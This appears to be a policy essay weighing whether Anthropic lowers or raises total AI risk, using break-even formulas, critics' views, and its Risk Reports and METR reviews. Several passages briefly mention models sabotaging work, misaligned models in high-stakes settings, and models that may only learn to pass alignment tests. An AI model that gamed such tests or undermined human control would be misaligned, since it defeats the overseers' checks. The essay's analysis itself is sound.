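In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models and a public roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund worried that other companies could copy the weaker promise without publishing similar documents.

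The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened similar pledges, but at least two of them started doing so before Anthropic dropped its own. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Google DeepMind also introduced a provision in 2025 for justifying a deployment by comparison with competitors.

An earlier change at Anthropic is more likely to have influenced OpenAI. Anthropic broadened its competitor exception in October 2024, and OpenAI adopted a similar clause six months later. But both companies could have taken the idea from METR's original proposal, and both faced the same competitive pressure to cut safety.

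So far, no company has clearly dropped a promise to pause because Anthropic dropped its own. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may be the first clear case. If OpenAI gives up a safeguard in the new version and defends the change with Anthropic's collective-action argument, Anthropic will share responsibility for it.

### Anthropic's promises to match its competitors

In Appendix A of its policy, Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two are its conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models, and the third covers individual safeguards.

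| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
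| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The hope stated in the policy is that such commitments will help avoid an accidental "race to the bottom" if other developers also invest in safety and show that they do. A rival that adopts an expensive precaution can expect to fall less far behind if it knows that Anthropic will adopt it too.

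But the second commitment is a weak way to start such a process. Suppose three developers all adopt it and are close together, so the first doesn't apply. If all three are strict, each must stay strict, but if all three are lax, none has to change. Even if one then becomes strict, the others don't have to follow, because the commitment binds a developer only when all its competitors are strict. Only the third commitment responds to a single company's improvement, but it covers only affordable safeguards and might not require any delay.

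All three also depend on knowing what happens inside other companies. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that information if rivals let them publish enough to compare companies' safeguards. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

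### Is the top high enough, and does the example have to come from the leader?

Mowshowitz objects that copying the best company helps little if that company is not safe enough, and he considers Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". He thinks Amodei's strategy makes sense only if competent engineering and moderate caution can reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level. If controlling superintelligence takes something nobody has discovered yet, rivals could copy all of Anthropic's practices and still fail to control it.

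Cotra points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment tests. An auditor with perfect access could therefore confirm that a company ran every test it promised and still not know whether the model was safe. Cotra thinks outside access is valuable, but worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is.

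Mowshowitz also objects that a developer can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first. Amodei agrees that this works "to some extent", though less powerfully than leading. So the question is whether the extra influence from leading justifies the extra speed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the example a leading developer sets for its rivals multiplies risk by 0.93, while its work brings dangerous capabilities forward by six months, which multiplies risk by 1.10. Together these effects raise risk by about 2 percent. A developer in second place might have half as much influence, for a multiplier of 0.965, and bring capabilities forward by only two months, for a multiplier of 1.03. Together these lower risk by about half a percent. If the developer lost nearly all of its influence by being in second place, it would raise risk by about 3 percent, and leading would be slightly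 better.

The two practices give little evidence that Anthropic needed the strongest model for rivals to copy it. OpenAI had the strongest model when Anthropic published its framework in 2023, and 11 companies still followed. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was ahead. Its closest rival promised within hours to match its policy on evaluators, but then signed agreements that gave them much less access. The comparison is rough, because giving evaluators employee-like access is a greater burden on a company than writing a policy. But how much of a burden a practice puts on a rival may matter more than who adopts it first.

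## Estimating the total for one developer: the dispute over Anthropic

People who agree on most of the facts about Anthropic still disagree about whether the world is safer with it, and Amodei thinks it is. In November 2026 he wrote that a company that built AI carefully and shared its methods could lower the overall risk compared with a world where it didn't exist. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he believes its record supports the strategy. He says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He doesn't quantify the benefit or the acceleration.

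Anthropic was more hesitant in its February *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the regular assessments that its policy now requires. It listed several ways it might speed up other developers, who can distil its models, obtain leaked secrets or work out its methods by studying what it releases. Its sales also attract investment to the field, and its orders for computing power lead suppliers to build more.

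Anthropic said it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI raises or lowers risk overall. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and new laws. But it may also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, though this argument is weaker if developers in those states can distil Claude too. It may also make powerful AI more likely to come from today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less prone to produce dangerous goals, and to arrive before hardware is extremely plentiful. Anthropic called these effects "meaningful caveats", did not quantify them, and concluded that its work so far passed a cost-benefit test for society.

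### What the critics compare Anthropic with

Some critics blame Anthropic's founders for much of the AI race. Several of them led the work at OpenAI that produced GPT-2 and GPT-3, published their methods, and then started a competitor. These critics think each step brought powerful AI so much closer that no later safety work could make up for it.

But the first step came before Anthropic existed, and GPT-3 would still have come out in 2020 if the founders had stayed at OpenAI. The scaling work may count against the founders, but only the second step belongs in an estimate of the company's effect. These critics accept that Anthropic has released models less recklessly than OpenAI, but they doubt that anyone can control a system more capable than people. If they are right, a careful company is hardly safer than a careless one. An early employee replied that many of the critics' factual claims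 were wrong and that he would have quit years ago if he agreed with them.

Other critics focus on governance. They say Anthropic has loosened its safety policy several times without announcing every change, and that it lobbied in 2024 to weaken SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. They also doubt that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a majority of Anthropic's board, has much influence in practice. If Anthropic drops promises when they become hard to keep, its current conduct makes it look safer than it will be when the stakes are highest.

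But the same critics say other AI companies behaved worse over the bill. They are partly comparing Anthropic with a better version of itself, which can show what the company should change but not whether the world would be safer without it. Anthropic counts among its contributions its analysis of the bill's pros and cons and its support for SB 53, a later bill that became law.

A third group argued in 2026 that some frontier company, no matter which, should shut down and announce that it can't make its product safe. They doubt that this would produce a global agreement by itself, but they expect it would lead governments and rivals to take the danger more seriously. They suggest that a company could instead spend all its money on safety research and on getting others to slow down.

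This case depends almost entirely on how rivals respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that risk is 18.7 percent with the company and would be 20 percent without it. Closing then adds 1.3 points. If the announcement might lead to an agreement that halves the 20 percent, the chance of that agreement must be at least 13 percent to offset the increase. Which company closes matters too. The public might think a struggling company was making excuses, but it would probably believe Anthropic, which investors valued at $1.5 trillion in November. However, Anthropic also leads the safety ratings, so its closing could add more risk.

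Some people remain undecided. One commentator points out that without Anthropic, the frontier would probably consist of only OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He asks whether governments would then test models as closely as they do now, and whether safety research could expect as much money. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sees both sides, and thinks a lot depends on how Anthropic acts in future. He adds to Anthropic's list of effects that companies push harder when they are behind, and he thinks Anthropic's lead is making OpenAI push much harder.

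| Who | World they compare with | Acceleration | Safety margin | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic never existed | Admits it, without a figure | Lowers risk | Lowers risk through example and shared methods |
| Anthropic in February | Anthropic leaves the frontier | Could raise or lower risk | Rates its own models' risk as low, without naming a replacement | Spreads good practices, but may speed rivals up |
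| Critics of the founders | The founders never scaled GPT-3 or started a company | Raises risk a great deal | Close to none | Raises risk by adding a competitor |
| Critics of its governance | Often a better Anthropic | Raises risk | Smaller than it looks | Lobbying weakens the rules for everyone |
| Supporters of a shutdown | A company closes now | Mostly left out | Mostly left out | Closing would warn governments and rivals |
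| The undecided commentator | Only OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead | Raises risk by an unknown amount | Probably lowers risk | Probably lowers risk |

### The break-even point

In the invented 20 percent example, the multipliers for earlier arrival and rivals' hurry, 1.10 and 1.08, together make 1.188. The developer breaks even if its safety margin cancels this, so the margin must be 1 / 1.188, or about 0.84. The margin depends on *q*, the developer's chance of building the decisive system, and *r*, its hazard divided by its replacement's. Solving for *r* gives

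break-even r = 1 − (1 − 1 / (acceleration × rivals' response)) / q

When *q* is 0.3, the developer lowers total risk only if its hazard is less than about 0.47 times its replacement's. At 0.5 times, total risk is 20.2 percent, almost the same as without the developer. At 0.8 times, it is 22.3 percent, so a developer that is a fifth less hazardous than its replacement still raises risk by more than two percentage points. If *q* is below about 0.16, even a perfectly safe developer raises risk, because it is too unlikely to build the system that matters.

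The two rough values of *r* for Anthropic based on SaferAI's ratings, 0.53 and 0.80, are both above 0.47. But six months is a long time for one company to bring capabilities forward. Without Anthropic, the frontier in spring 2026 would probably have been a few weeks to a few months behind where it was. The next table shows the break-even value of *r* for shorter periods and other responses from rivals, if *q* stays at 0.3 and each extra year of preparation cuts risk by 17 percent.

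| Capabilities arrive sooner by | Rivals become more careful (0.95) | Rivals don't react (1.00) | Rivals hurry (1.08) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.12 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 3 months | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 6 months | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the top left cell, the developer can be 12 percent more hazardous than its replacement without adding to total risk, because of its good influence on others. In the bottom right cell, it must be less than half as hazardous as its replacement to avoid adding to the total. Amodei and his critics could therefore agree on how careful Anthropic is and still disagree about whether it raises or lowers catastrophic risk.

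### Which input matters most

Changing the inputs one at a time and measuring how far the total moves from 20.2 percent can show which estimate most needs better evidence. But some inputs affect more than one part of the formula. A developer that is more likely to be first also brings capabilities forward by more. And if the rivals' multiplier of 1.08 comes from their hurrying by about five months, the value of a year of preparation affects both that multiplier and the one for acceleration. The last column of the table accounts for these links.

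| Input | Range | Total risk if only this changes | Total risk with the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months by which the developer speeds things up | 1 to 12 | 18.6% to 22.1% | No link assumed |
| Cut in risk from each extra year | 5% to 50% | 18.8% to 26.0% | 17.8% to 32.1% |
| Chance of building the decisive system (*q*) | 0.1 to 0.6 | 22.6% to 16.6% | 21.0% to 20.9% |
| Hazard relative to the replacement (*r*) | 0.25 to 1.2 | 18.4% to 25.2% | No link assumed |
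| Rivals' multiplier | 0.90 to 1.25 | 16.8% to 23.4% | No link assumed |

*q* hardly matters once the estimate includes its link to how far the developer brings capabilities forward. A developer with a 60 percent chance of being first would bring them forward by 21 months instead of six, and the lost time would cancel nearly all the benefit of its being the careful one. Changing *q* without that link makes it seem to matter a great deal, and a careful company then appears to have a strong reason to try to win.

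The estimate depends most on how much an extra year reduces risk, and many arguments on both sides lead to the same question. Some of Anthropic's defenders ask how much extra time could justify leaving the work to people who worry less about AI. Under the formula, losing a developer with a safety margin of 0.85 raises risk by about 18 percent. To make up for that, the world needs to gain about three months if each extra year halves the risk, ten and a half months if each year cuts it by 17 percent, and more than three years if each year cuts it by 5 percent.

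Better evidence on this would help in judging every developer. The next priority is *r*, because changing it alone moves the estimate over nearly as wide a range as changing any other single input.

### How to make a fair estimate

An estimate should begin with a precise alternative, such as "Anthropic closes on 1 January 2027". Before estimating any risks, the estimators should write down who would take over Anthropic's staff, chips and customers, so that nobody can choose a replacement afterwards to suit the answer they want.

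They should then give ranges. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that the acceleration multiplier is between 1.02 and 1.20, the safety margin between 0.75 and 0.95, and the rivals' multiplier between 0.90 and 1.25. Multiplying the 20 percent by the three lowest figures gives 13.8 percent, and multiplying it by the three highest gives 28.5 percent. But all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme unless their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, the 90 percent range for the total is roughly 16 to 25 percent, which still includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

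The errors in the three multipliers are probably not independent. For example, if nobody can control a superintelligent system, the acceleration multiplier and the safety margin are both close to 1. A good model would therefore start from the shared causes, such as how hard control is and how likely the developer is to be first, and calculate all three multipliers from them. Running the model thousands of times with different starting values would show in what share of runs the developer lowers risk.

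Several people should make the estimate before seeing one another's answers. They should include some who want AI development to stop and some who think Anthropic does good, but nobody who owns its shares. Anthropic could pay for the work, as long as somebody else chooses the estimators. They should publish each answer as well as the average, because a wide spread is informative.

Nobody will ever observe the world without Anthropic, so the estimators can't check the total. They can record forecasts of things that people will observe. These could include how far OpenAI's best model will be behind Anthropic's when the six-week delay ends, whether a rival will adopt the 14-day rule by the end of 2027, and how many serious incidents outside evaluators will find at each company. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which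 counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it an 80 percent chance scores 0.64, and someone who gave it a 30 percent chance scores 0.09. Estimators who score well on these questions would deserve more weight on the ones that nobody can check.

### When a developer judges itself

A developer that estimates its own effect on risk has a reason to want a low estimate. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its share sale, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also said that the returns on safety spending were unclear, and stressed that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive. If Anthropic concluded that the world would be safer without it, its investors could lose a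 lot of money.

The bias can arise without dishonesty. People who think Anthropic does harm mostly don't apply for jobs there, and some employees who come to think so leave, so a request for internal criticism reaches mainly people who have already decided to stay. An error of 5 percent in any single multiplier would also be almost impossible to notice, but such errors compound. Suppose the true multipliers are 1.10, 0.94 and 1.08, so risk rises from 20 percent to 22.3 percent. If the company's analysts estimate each multiplier 5 percent too low, they get 19.1 percent and conclude that the company lowers risk.

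Mowshowitz says Anthropic obviously can't be objective about whether its work passes a cost-benefit test. Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, accepts a milder version of the point. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which assesses the company against its charter, she writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

Both sides can check their reasoning for bias by swapping the names. Anthropic's analysts could write the case for continuing as if OpenAI had submitted it, with OpenAI as the careful company and Anthropic as the one that would replace it, and see whether they would still accept each step. Critics should try the same with their own case. Someone who has argued for years that Anthropic should not exist also has a reputation to protect, and might be much less convinced by an identical argument against a company they liked.

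### What Anthropic's policy requires

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, partly addresses this bias. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. It must say more if two conditions hold: it judges that systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis. Its Risk Report must then cover four topics:

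1. how its present and future models and safeguards compare with competitors'
2. how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
3. any benefits of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier, including for safety research and policy
4. what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

A Risk Report normally needs approval from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. If marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. If the analysis plays only a minor role, Anthropic must disclose it but needs no extra approval. The policy doesn't say how to tell a major role from a minor one.

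The first topic covers much of the safety margin. The third and fourth cover the helpful side of rivals' response, since Anthropic's research and lobbying can make other companies more careful. No topic covers the acceleration effect, which is how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive because of Anthropic, or whether its releases make rivals hurry. The third topic includes the benefits of advancing the frontier but not the harms.

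The first condition may also be harder to meet than it looks. In its February report, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Suppose that risk is 2 percent, but the actual industry poses a risk of 15 percent because some developers are careless. Only the 2 percent would count under the February definition, so Anthropic would not have to cover the four topics. Yet careless rivals are what would tempt it to argue from marginal risk. Anthropic could fix this by also reporting its estimate of the risk from the actual industry.

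### The Risk Reports so far

Neither of Anthropic's first two Risk Reports appears to have used the provision. In February, Anthropic rated the risk as low or very low in all four of its priority areas: sabotage by its models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It said these ratings held for both marginal and absolute risk, so the condition that absolute risk be high was not met.

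Anthropic raised one rating in its August *Risk Report* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it changed the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the summer's security incidents. The company did not plan to release its strongest internal model but was not slowing development broadly. It still considered the risk of the most serious harms low, so the condition was apparently unmet again.

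Both reports discussed acceleration, which the rules do not require. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged in August that others distil its models, use Claude to advance their own AI and learn from its research, and that its success attracts investment. Anthropic again concluded that the benefits of its work outweigh the harms. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

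METR has nevertheless reviewed parts of both reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

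METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more private information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

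All three reviews examined the danger from Anthropic's own models. Their scope did not include the cost-benefit test or the question of who would replace the company. In February Anthropic said that it may have to rely more on its case for staying at the frontier if the risks from its models rise.
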